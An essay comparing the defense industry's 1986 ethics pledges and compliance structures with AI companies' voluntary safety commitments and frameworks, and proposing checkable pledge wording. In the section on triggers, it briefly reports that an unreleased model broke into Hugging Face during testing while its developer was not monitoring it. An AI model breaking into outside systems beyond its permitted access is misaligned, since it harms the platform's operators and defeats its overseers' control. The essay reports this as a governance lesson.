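# What Defense Contractor Ethics Reforms Suggest for AI Company Self-Governance

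## The procurement scandals and the pledges that followed

Self-governance means that a company or an industry sets rules for its own conduct and checks its own compliance. Large US defense contractors formally and publicly pledged to govern themselves in 1986, after several years of fraud cases over military contracts. During the next two decades, the government built sentencing rules, disclosure duties and purchasing sanctions around pledges of that kind. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began making pledges in 2023. People designing or judging an AI pledge can therefore study the defense contractors' pledge, which has a forty-year record.

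### Defense purchasing in 1985

The US Department of Defense buys its weapons from private companies. In 1985 it placed contracts worth about $164 billion, and 70 percent of the money went to 100 firms, according to *Conduct and Accountability* (1986), a report by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management. The Department dealt with some 60,000 prime contractors (firms that contract directly with the government) and hundreds of thousands of other suppliers, and handled an average of 56,000 contract actions every working day.

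A submarine or a missile has no ordinary market price. So the government either reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, or negotiates a fixed price from the contractor's own cost estimates. Either way it depends on figures that the seller supplies, and much of the fraud of the 1980s exploited that dependence. Four kinds of misconduct came up again and again:

- Labor mischarging means billing the government for hours that employees did not work on the contract in question. General Electric pleaded guilty in May 1985 to defrauding the Air Force of $800,000 on a Minuteman missile project, after a former employee admitted altering time cards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Pleads Guilty, Is Fined $1 Million in Missile Fraud* (1985).
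- Defective pricing means negotiating a price on cost data that are inaccurate, incomplete or out of date. A unit of Litton Industries inflated prices on about 45 contracts for radar and other electronics between 1975 and 1984, and Litton agreed to pay $15 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Temporarily Bars Litton From Defense Work*.
- Product substitution means delivering something worse, or less thoroughly tested, than the contract requires. Federal authorities charged two California firms with supplying inferior or untested parts, including a missile guidance component, in a case that the Los Angeles Times' *Military Parts Called Inferior; Two Firms Charged* describes.
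- A kickback is a payment from a supplier to someone at the contractor who can send work its way. The Congressional Research Service's *General Dynamics Corp* (1985) lists alleged kickbacks to P. Takis Veliotis, a former executive of that company, among seven matters then under investigation.

General Dynamics also supplied the detail that the public remembered. At a House hearing in February 1985 Representative John Dingell read out an item of $26.25 for boarding a dog and asked whether taxpayers were paying for it. Multinational Monitor dates the peak of press interest in military procurement to that period. Within about a year the Pentagon twice suspended the company and twice reinstated it. (Suspension is a temporary exclusion from new government contracts; debarment is a longer one.)

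The sums in any one case could be small, but in May 1985 the government had 131 investigations pending against 45 of the Defense Department's 100 largest contractors. Investigators had opened twelve against a single company in under two years.

Few of these investigations produced quick results. In *Defense Procurement Fraud* (1986), the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, tracked cases that military investigators sent to a special fraud unit at the Justice Department. Between October 1982 and December 1985, the unit received 486 cases for advice or a decision on prosecution, 156 of them involving top-100 contractors or their subsidiaries. By July 1986, only 64 of the 486, or 13 percent, had led to criminal, civil or administrative action. About half were still open, so the final share may have been higher.

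Nobody had a good figure for the money lost. The loss was unknown in 28 percent of the 486 cases, and the unit's chief cautioned that the remaining figures were first estimates, which the Department had not always revised. In a national survey in January 1986, the average respondent believed that waste and fraud consumed almost half the defense budget.

### Why the Packard Commission chose self-governance

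In July 1985, President Reagan had appointed the commission behind that survey, usually called the Packard Commission after its chairman, David Packard, who was also chairman of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission thought the public was mistaken about the extent of fraud, and that inefficiency cost the country far more than dishonesty did. It still took the public's mistrust seriously because it believed this mistrust could erode support for defense programs and drive good companies out of the business.

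Its argument for self-governance began with the volume of contracting, which was so large that "no conceivable number of additional federal auditors, inspectors, investigators, and prosecutors" could police the system fully. Criminal law was no substitute, because the Justice Department declined to prosecute roughly six in ten of the possible fraud cases that federal agencies referred. It declined them because some lacked proof beyond reasonable doubt, some involved little money, and prosecutors were short of time.

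The Commission also doubted that extra oversight would be worthwhile. The Pentagon's inspector general had examined 25 government reviews at two contractor sites and found needless duplication in 14 of them. A company could also study its internal controls continuously, which neither government auditors nor its outside accountants could match.

The President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management concluded that contractors had to build what people now call compliance programs, meaning the code, training, reporting channels, monitoring and discipline by which a company tries to prevent and detect violations. In his foreword to the Commission's *A Quest for Excellence* (1986), Packard wrote that "legions" of government auditors and investigators would not produce excellence in defense management. But the Commission also called for continued, aggressive enforcement of civil and criminal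 law, and it expected self-policing to make government oversight work better.

It also warned that contractors that failed to act risked government action that might be "both excessive and unavailing". The pledge that followed was voluntary in that no law required it, but the industry made it in response to a fairly explicit threat.

The government's inability to police an industry alone is a good reason to want the industry's help, but it isn't evidence that the industry will provide it. The Commission's own research should have made it more cautious. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit that surveyed contractors for the Commission, found that 73 percent of responding firms had written codes of conduct by 1979 and 92 percent by the end of 1985. Codes spread during the same years in which many of the frauds took place, and only 27 percent of the codes dealt with defective pricing.

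The Commission replied that too many firms treated writing a code as the end of the job, and it distinguished real responsibility from "a mere facade of compliance". Later writers call the facade cosmetic compliance, meaning a program that gives the appearance of control without changing conduct. The distinction is sound, but someone outside must be able to tell the two apart, and the public was not sure it could trust the contractors on this. Nine in ten Americans in the January survey thought strict codes could reduce fraud and waste. They split almost evenly on whether contractors would live up to codes they had written for themselves.

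### The Defense Industry Initiative

Defense contractors began organizing their own reforms before the Commission had finished its work. In the late spring of 1986, a few months after the Commission's interim report, representatives of 18 contractors met and drafted six principles, which became the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct (DII). Signatories promised, among other things, to keep and teach a written code, protect employees who reported violations of it, disclose their own breaches of procurement law to the government, and account publicly for all of this.

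The number of original signatories is a little uncertain. The Defense Industry Initiative (DII)'s *1996 Annual Report to the Public and the Defense Industry* (1997) counts 24 in June 1986, whereas the Packard Commission counted at least 32 that same month. The DII's later history, *About DII*, gives 32 by July. By the 1996 report, the DII had 47 signatories, including virtually all of the top 25 contractors, and mergers had already reduced the number. Together they held nearly half of the prime contract awards that went to the top 100. The DII therefore covered the most important firms, but tens of thousands of smaller contractors did not join.

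Jack Welch of General Electric was the first chair of its steering committee. GE had pleaded guilty in the Minuteman case a year earlier, and it later paid a $10 million criminal fine for a separate fraud from 1982 to 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Electric Is Fined $10 Million for Defense Fraud*. One can read Welch's role as contrition or as public relations. The conduct in both cases came before the pledge, so neither case shows whether GE kept it.

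The people who recommended self-governance were closely tied to those who practiced it. Rhett Dawson, the Commission's executive director, became the DII's first coordinator in July 1986, and Packard's company appears on the DII's 1996 membership list. The recommendation may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for evidence from people with less of a stake in it.

Contractors also had a more immediate motive than the Commission's warning. The Pentagon imposed 78 suspensions and debarments in 1980 and 652 in 1985. The Los Angeles Times noted in its report on Litton that the Pentagon was using suspensions to demand better accounting and corporate codes of ethics. A firm that signed the DII in 1986 was promising, in part, what its largest customer had already begun to insist on, so it is hard to credit the pledge alone with whatever the signatories did next.

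### Operation Ill Wind

The next test came late in 1986, when an official of a defense firm in northern Virginia told the FBI that a consultant had offered to sell him inside information that would help the firm win a Pentagon contract. The firm and the FBI together persuaded the consultant to cooperate, and agents then obtained court orders to tap 26 telephone lines in five states. The investigation, Operation Ill Wind, became public on June 14, 1988, when agents searched for corporate records in ten states.

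Investigators found that companies had hired consultants with contacts inside the Pentagon, and that the consultants brought back confidential material such as rivals' presentations and officials' internal rankings of the bids. In some cases, the Pentagon contacts received bribes.

The most senior official convicted was Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, who was sentenced to four years in prison. Unisys, a computer and electronics company, admitted bribing Paisley, another Navy official and a former deputy assistant secretary of the Air Force, according to The Seattle Times' *Unisys Corp. Pleads Guilty To Fraud* (1991). CNN Money (1993) reports that Unisys had to pay $163 million plus the cost of the investigation. By the time the last case closed, after seven and a half years, prosecutors had convicted 64 officials, consultants and executives and had collected or secured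 $250 million in penalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Giant Litton Pleads Guilty to Fraud*. The companies convicted included Grumman, Loral, Teledyne and United Technologies.

Litton's offenses ran from March 1987 to June 1988, so at least some of the misconduct took place after the industry's leaders had promised to reform. That isn't enough to conclude that the pledge had failed within two years. Teledyne, Unisys and United Technologies all appear on the DII's 1996 list of members, but the list gives no joining dates, so we can't tell which of them had already signed when their people were buying information.

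The DII saw the affair as revealing a gap in its principles and amended them to cover marketing practices, sensitive information and the control of consultants. The case began when a contractor's employee reported an approach and the company cooperated, which is roughly how self-governance should work. But the rest of the investigation depended on wiretaps and search warrants, which no corporate ethics office can obtain.

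### Two timelines

The government's later additions came slowly, and a fresh scandal preceded the last of them:

- 1986: Contractors sign the DII.
- 1991: The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines take effect. These are the US rules for punishing convicted organizations, and they lower the fine for a company that has an effective compliance program or reports its own offense.
- 2003: A scandal breaks at Boeing, by then a longstanding DII member, over its use of a competitor's information. The company settled with the government for $615 million in 2006, as Kidwell, in *OSI's $615M fraud recovery*, recounts.
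- 2008: The mandatory disclosure rule obliges contractors to report credible evidence of certain crimes and false claims. Telling the government about one's own violations had been a voluntary promise for 22 years.

The AI companies' history is much shorter:

- July 2023: Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) make voluntary commitments at the White House on testing, security and the sharing of information.
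- September 2023 onwards: Companies begin to publish safety frameworks, policies that state which model risks a company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Anthropic's comes first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow within a year.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies from several countries promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes it.

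The accord shares some features with the 1986 pledge. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it followed a series of alarming safety failures and that its text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". President Trump called it "morally binding". The people involved already disagree about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

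Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, raised the same issue about the first White House pledge. They could not say whether it would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it, or how much force it would have without legislation. In the defense industry, law did eventually follow the promises, though the first piece took five years and the disclosure duty took twenty-two. The lessons for AI companies and their overseers depend on which of the contractors' promises changed conduct by themselves, which did so only once penalties backed them, and whether the same would hold for companies that depend far less on the government as a customer.

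## Writing commitments that can be checked

An outsider can judge whether a company kept a promise only if the wording makes clear what would count as keeping it. Defense contractors seriously attempted this in 1986, when they wrote six broad principles and attached a questionnaire that turned them into questions, nearly all answerable with yes or no. The AI companies that made commitments at the White House in 2023 attached nothing similar, so outside researchers later wrote the questions.

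### Six principles and eighteen questions

The Defense Industry Initiative printed the principles in full in its 1996 report. In shortened form, each company promised to:

1. have a written code of business ethics and adhere to it;
2. train its employees in their personal responsibilities under the code;
3. let employees report violations of the code without fear of retribution;
4. monitor its own compliance with procurement law, and adopt procedures for voluntarily disclosing violations to the government;
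5. live up to standards that protect the whole industry's integrity, which in practice meant attending a yearly forum on best practices and having outside directors review compliance;
6. account to the public by answering the questionnaire every year.

The questionnaire had 18 questions. (Outside accountants attested to the answers at first, a check that the DII later relaxed.) A "yes" proves more for some questions than for others. One can sort the 1995 version like this:

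| What a "yes" establishes | Sample questions, shortened | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | Is there a written code? Does it cover risk areas, including marketing? Is there a procedure for reporting violations to the government? | 6 |
| A procedure runs | Does the company train employees in the code? Can they report to someone other than their supervisor? Does anyone follow up the reports? | 12 |
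| Conduct changed | None | 0 |

Sorting questions between the first two rows is a matter of judgment, but it is hard to justify moving any into the third. The closest is the question of whether the company continuously monitors adherence to the code and to procurement law, but a company could answer yes regardless of what it found.

A contractor could truthfully answer yes to all eighteen questions on the DII questionnaire in a year when its staff were altering time cards. The DII did not ask how many reports employees had made, how many violations the company had confirmed, or how many of those it had disclosed. In its 1996 report, the DII cited the completed questionnaires as a sign that all signatories had taken their obligations seriously, but a questionnaire that every company passes can't distinguish the best program from the worst.

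There are decent reasons to ask about procedures. Fraud is hidden, and a company that looks harder will find more of it, so a raw count of violations could make an honest firm look worse than a careless one. A missing hotline, by contrast, is a definite gap that the company can close. The questions set a reasonable minimum standard, but it was a mistake to treat meeting it as proof of good conduct.

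### What the contractors' codes left out

The Ethics Resource Center's survey for the Packard Commission suggests how little a "yes" to the first question could mean. In December 1985 the Center sent a questionnaire to 91 defense contractors, and 61 replied in time. It also read the codes that firms sent in.

The President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management summarized the result by saying that only a third of the codes explicitly addressed the areas of contracting where misconduct was most common. The Center's percentages are mostly a little lower. Four kinds of misconduct kept recurring in the 1980s, and the codes covered them unevenly: kickbacks appeared in 89 percent of codes, the accuracy of time cards in 46 percent, and the substitution of materials and defective pricing in only 27 percent each. Companies had included the rules any business would think of but had often left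 out those specific to selling weapons to the government.

Many employees never saw the rules. Although 93 percent of firms said they relied on distributing a written code to communicate their policies, only half of the firms with codes gave a copy to every employee. In many firms, only senior managers received one. Half of the codes explained how to report a violation, and many of those told employees to go to their immediate supervisor, who might be the person involved. Only 21 percent of the codes protected employees who reported violations.

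These figures may make the industry look better than it was, because a third of the firms did not reply in time and firms with good programs may have been more likely to reply. They may also make it look worse, since some companies, as the Center accepted, probably covered the missing topics in other policies.

The DII's questionnaire addressed some of these failings. It asked whether everyone principally involved in defense work received the code, and whether employees could report concerns to someone other than their supervisors. But it did not ask whether the code covered pricing, time cards or substituted parts. The later version refers only to "risk areas", which each company could define.

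### The amendments after Ill Wind

In February 1986, before the next scandal, the Center also warned that a company that rewards its marketing staff for gathering intelligence on competitors but gives them no guidelines may in effect be encouraging them to break the law. It added that consultants could face the same pressure. The original DII questionnaire addressed this only by asking whether the code governed employees' dealings with suppliers, consultants and customers, a gap that Operation Ill Wind later exposed.

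The amended principles required codes to address marketing explicitly, including how companies collected competitive information and used consultants. Codes had to describe limits on the information that employees or consultants could seek or receive, and consultants had to follow the company's code. The DII added two corresponding questions. These changes were an improvement because the new text named the conduct that had caused the trouble.

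Each company still decided what the limits were and how to supervise its consultants. The principles committed each signatory only to "policies and programs to meet its management needs". The Packard Commission had defended this kind of latitude, arguing that contractors differed too much in size, products and geography for one system of controls to suit them all. That seems right for the design of programs, but it meant that two companies could give the same answer about very different programs.

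By 1995 the questionnaire covered more subjects, but it had dropped two of the 1986 questions. One had asked for details of how the company communicated with its staff. The other had asked whether outside accountants had to comment to the board on how effective the company's procedures were, and it was the only question that touched on whether any of this worked.

The Defense Industry Initiative's current text, *DII Principles*, dates from November 2013 and is vaguer than the original. Its five principles commit members to act honestly and "nurture an ethical culture", and accountability now means public reports that describe members' efforts. This vagueness probably matters less than it would have in 1986, because by 2013 federal rules had made some of the original promises compulsory.

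### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. The commitments did not define success. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without saying how much would be enough.

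The researchers turned 30 excerpts from the commitments into yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published itself by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. The two initially agreed on 75.6 percent, which the team calls substantial, though two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the ambiguous way the White House and the companies worded the commitments.

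The first seven signers averaged 69.0 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3 percent.

Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average was very low, though Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The two figures differ because they list Palantir among the companies with zero in one place and give it full marks in another.

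The scores measure disclosure. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 percent partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

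The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody measured what the companies were doing beforehand. The researchers suspect that the early signers scored higher because the commitments already fitted the way they worked.

The DII contractors wrote their own questions and reported that all of them had done what the principles required, while the AI companies averaged 53 percent on questions written by outsiders. I don't think this shows that the contractors behaved better.

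The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is harsher and broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts chose their own weightings, and the institute says it could not independently verify what companies told it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights. The grades are best read as informed opinion, and anyone drafting a commitment will find the index's side-by-side comparison of the companies'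 frameworks more useful.

### How safety frameworks set thresholds

Safety frameworks have a better basic form than the 2023 commitments because they are conditional promises, but they differ a good deal in how they specify the condition. The table uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute compared.

| Company and version | Harm the company wants to prevent | How it sets the threshold |
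|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compliance framework of March 2026 | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Capabilities described in words, in two tiers for each risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" and "Critical" capabilities, described mostly in words |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Severe harm", with no figure | Critical capability levels described in words, with earlier alert thresholds |
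| Meta, April 2026 | Listed catastrophic outcomes | Test scores for some cyber risks; no disclosed thresholds for chemical and biological risks |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Some numerical thresholds, without specified safeguards attached |

Anthropic's figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, and the company applies a more extreme standard in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a second framework in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. So some of this wording now comes from legislators, and the companies' purely voluntary promises are in separate documents.

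The institute's reviewers want more numbers, and they are generally right, because a company can decide for itself when it has crossed a threshold defined only in words. But xAI's framework shows that a number is not enough. Unless the company also commits to a specific action when it crosses the threshold, outsiders can check the number but not whether the company kept its commitment.

A threshold written in words can also have consequences. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level. It paused work on the model. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected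 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written the rule before it needed it, and applying it interrupted the model's development and required stronger safeguards.

### How companies have revised their promises

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Several have done so in the past two years:

- February 2025: Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.
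- April 2025: OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The old Critical level described a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument that thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found unconvincing.
- April 2025: In the same revision, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other developers' models. It must acknowledge this publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its own safeguards must remain more protective than the others'.
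- By spring 2026: Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pause commitments.
- August 2026: OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again, most of which dated from 2023 and, in its view, no longer fitted its models.

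Not every revision weakened a framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. A critic of that version, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it was more sensibly structured and much better on misaligned models inside the company, but complained that its safeguards sections set no level of assurance, so that the document was not "much of a commitment". Google DeepMind has since added manipulation and misalignment to its framework. Companies need to be able to amend their frameworks because knowledge of these risks changes quickly.

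The competitor clauses are harder to assess. A careful company that stops alone falls behind careless ones and may leave the world no safer. But these clauses also let every company use another as its excuse, and the institute's reviewers see this as an incentive for a race to the bottom. Both arguments seem correct to me, so I would judge such a clause by whether an outsider could tell when it applies. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards at least include a public statement. The companies' recent support for a joint pause is much vaguer. It doesn't say what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

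The DII had no competitor clause. Its fifth principle made each signatory answerable to the others for the industry's reputation. But a code and a hotline cost much less than halting a leading product, so the contractors had far less reason to want such a clause.

Companies sometimes do more than their written commitments require. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its written promise is unlikely to explain the pause, because Anthropic had already weakened it.

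### Rewriting one pledge

Some AI companies have written promises that can be checked. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It set a target date of January 1, 2027 and named a comparative report as the evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October 2026 and keeps the original wording beside the result. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic promised, although the company judged its own success.

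The 2023 commitments can serve as raw material for a similar exercise. To protect model weights, the signers promised, among other things, "establishing a robust insider threat detection program". Nobody can say when such a program is robust, or when it should be ready. A checkable version could read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

- **Actor:** The company's chief security officer is responsible.
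- **Trigger:** The duty begins when the company starts a training run larger than any it has completed, or when a model reaches the High level in its safety framework, whichever comes first.
- **Action:** The officer restricts access to the weights to a list of named staff, logs every use, and has a separate team attempt mock thefts.
- **Deadline:** The restrictions and logs are in place within 30 days. The first mock theft follows within 90 days, and another every six months.
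- **Evidence:** Twice a year the company publishes the number of people with access, the number of mock thefts attempted and the number detected. It keeps the logs for an outside assessor.

The trigger, the condition that brings a commitment into force, deserves the most care. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A duty that begins only when a company judges a model dangerous will fail when the company mistakes a dangerous model for a safe one. The size of a training run is a crude substitute for that judgment, since a smaller run can produce a more capable model, but the company knows the size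 in advance and an assessor can verify it.

The evidence also goes beyond the DII's questionnaire. The access list and the logs show only that a procedure runs, whereas the share of mock thefts detected gives some indication of whether it works. Publishing that share would reveal little about the defenses, which partly addresses the worry about secrecy. A company could still inflate its results by staging easy thefts, so someone outside it would need to examine the attempts.

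Companies may refuse to sign a precise promise because others could see them break it. A drafter may therefore have to choose between a strict text with few signatories and a loose one with many. The DII chose the second option, as did the White House in 2023.

The pledge also needs a rule for how it can be amended. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework eleven days after reporting that Astra might have crossed the framework's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the changes, which included stricter monitoring, as a response to growing risk. The next company to rewrite a rule at such a moment might loosen it. The pledge could therefore require 60 days' public notice of any change, including the old text and the reasons for the change, and could keep the old terms in force for every model that has already met the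 trigger.

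## Assigning responsibility inside the company

A written commitment does little unless particular people have to keep it and others can find out when they don't. The President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management recommended four arrangements: line managers who answer for conduct, internal auditors who do not report to the people they audit, a confidential channel for employees' reports, and a board committee of outside directors. By the 1990s, DII members reported having most of these. It is much less clear whether the people in those posts had the time, staff and independence to do the job, and the same doubt applies to AI companies now.

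### What each part guards against

Imagine a contractor with two contracts, one at a fixed price and over budget, the other with costs that the government reimburses. The manager of the fixed-price job tells his engineers to charge some of their hours to the reimbursable contract, so the government pays for work that the company should have absorbed. Each part of the Commission's structure addresses a different way in which this could continue unnoticed:

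- **Line managers:** If ethics belongs only to an ethics office, the manager can treat the budget as his job and honesty as somebody else's. The Commission wanted companies to include the code of conduct in regular performance evaluations. The DII questionnaire likewise asked whether companies judged supervisors at all levels by how they implemented the code.
- **Internal auditors:** Someone has to compare the time cards with the work. An auditor who reports to the manager, or to the manager's boss, has a reason to soften the findings. The Commission therefore wanted auditors to have a direct line to the board's audit committee, and never to report to an official responsible for what they were auditing.
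- **A confidential channel:** The engineers know that the hours are false, but the person they would normally tell is the one who gave the order. The Commission wanted them to be able to go straight to senior management or an outside director.
- **A board committee:** Senior executives may know about the false charges or benefit from them. Directors who are not employees can act against executives, but only if they have facts and advice from elsewhere. The Commission said that the committee should be able to hire its own lawyers, auditors and experts at the company's expense.

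The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to restrict its use of subpoenas for internal audit material, because auditors who expect an investigator to read their reports may write less frankly. This is a drawback of the design, since the material most useful to management is also what an outsider would most like to see. In the Commission's audit survey, 67 percent of business units already made internal audit reports available to the Pentagon's contract auditors, and 45 percent shared the underlying working papers.

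### Internal audit in 1986

Peat Marwick, an accounting firm, conducted that survey by sending questionnaires to 250 business units of major contractors, and more than 210 replied. Over a quarter had no formal internal audit function, and 58 percent had fewer than ten internal auditors. These staffs were thin, given that the units together employed more than 1.3 million people. Almost two-thirds did not audit all the areas they were supposed to within three years.

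The first figure makes the lack of auditing look worse than it was. Nearly all the units that explained why they had no audit function said corporate or group auditors covered them, though a distant audit team may visit less often and know less about local contracts.

Peat Marwick's tables do little to support the Commission's further claim that managers' requests largely determined what auditors examined. Managers' requests influenced the choice at 186 of 187 units, but so did signs of trouble at 183 and the need to follow up earlier findings at 172. Audit staff made the final decision about scope at roughly 60 percent of units. Peat Marwick warned more narrowly that managers' requests could use up the auditors' time and leave critical areas unexamined.

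The reporting lines are more worrying. Of the 155 units with an audit group, 69 had the group report to the chief financial officer, 24 to the controller, who heads accounting, and only 24 to the board's audit committee. Peat Marwick considered the chief financial officer senior enough to protect the auditors' independence, which is probably right for an audit of warehouse security. But finance departments usually run the systems that produce cost estimates and bills, and much of the fraud of the 1980s went through those systems. Under the Commission's own rule, many of these auditors therefore reported to the wrong person for the audits that mattered most.

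None of this shows that a finance chief suppressed a finding. The units described themselves, and Peat Marwick did not ask what happened when an auditor criticized someone powerful. An assessor can see from a reporting line where pressure could come from, but needs actual cases to learn whether anyone applied it.

Auditors also need to understand what they are auditing. Of the units surveyed, 56 gave their auditors no formal training in the main contracting rules or in detecting fraud. One company told Peat Marwick that its auditors had done few contract-specific audits, partly because they lacked the expertise, and that it had not decided which department should do them. This problem is harder for an AI company. An accountant can confirm that a safety test took place, but judging whether it was a good one takes a machine-learning researcher, who may well work for the team under review.

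### Ethics directors with other jobs

In late 1996 the Defense Industry Initiative surveyed the ethics directors of 38 member companies by telephone. These directors typically maintained the code, planned training and helped resolve hotline calls. Seventeen spent a quarter of their time or less on ethics and compliance, while 15 spent more than three-quarters. Twelve had no staff, not counting secretaries and people in other departments who answered to them only informally.

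The industry had probably improved since 1985, when the Ethics Resource Center found ombudsmen (officials who receive employees' concerns) at 28 percent of the contractors it surveyed. More than half of those ombudsmen spent less than a quarter of their time on the role, and none reported to the board's ethics committee. At nearly two-thirds of the companies with an ombudsman, employees could contact the ombudsman through their own supervisors, which undermines the purpose of the role. But the two surveys used different questions and covered different companies, so they can't measure the change.

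Time and staff show how much ethics work a director can do, but they are poor measures of the director's independence. A general counsel who spends a fifth of the week on ethics may have more power to stop a bad contract than a full-time ethics director whom nobody consults. The DII found that directors who were general counsel or former lawyers typically had larger staffs. A small firm may also need only a part-time director, and the DII did not break down the answers by company size.

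The survey found some possible conflicts of interest. The directors' other duties included finance and contract administration, which the code was meant to control. Thirteen reported to the general counsel, whose job includes defending the company, and 18 reported to the chair, chief executive or president. Reporting to the top gives a director access and visible backing, but little protection when the chief executive is the problem. Twenty-four said they briefed the board or one of its committees.

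The DII could have learned more by asking who could dismiss the ethics director, or when a director had last overruled a senior manager. It did ask the full-time directors what had happened to their predecessors. Six directors had predecessors, four of whom had retired and two of whom still worked for the company. That is mildly reassuring, but six people are far too few to show that the job was safe.

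### Do hotlines work?

Employees often know about misconduct first. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that tips exposed nearly 40 percent of fraud cases. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. Some of that gap may exist because law enforcement gets the best-hidden frauds.

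Soltes tested whether hotlines worked by sending nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, about financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. But more than 90 percent responded promptly, which suggests that most hotlines are not just for show. Thirteen percent of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and firms with more regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

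A prompt reply doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, where employees called more than seven times over two years about one theft scheme before anyone investigated it properly. The scheme cost over $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

Sending reports to outside directors does not fully solve this. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members assessed an allegation against corporate executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to commit resources to them, and a study of 84 chief audit executives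 and their deputies had similar results. A company that offers anonymity should therefore also set minimum steps for investigating anonymous reports, or directors may discount the reports that frightened employees are most likely to make.

The best evidence suggests that a rise in internal reports is a good sign, although managers tend to take it as bad news. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They had summarized an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose use of their reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. Stubben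 and Welch found no evidence that active internal systems were associated with more reports to regulators.

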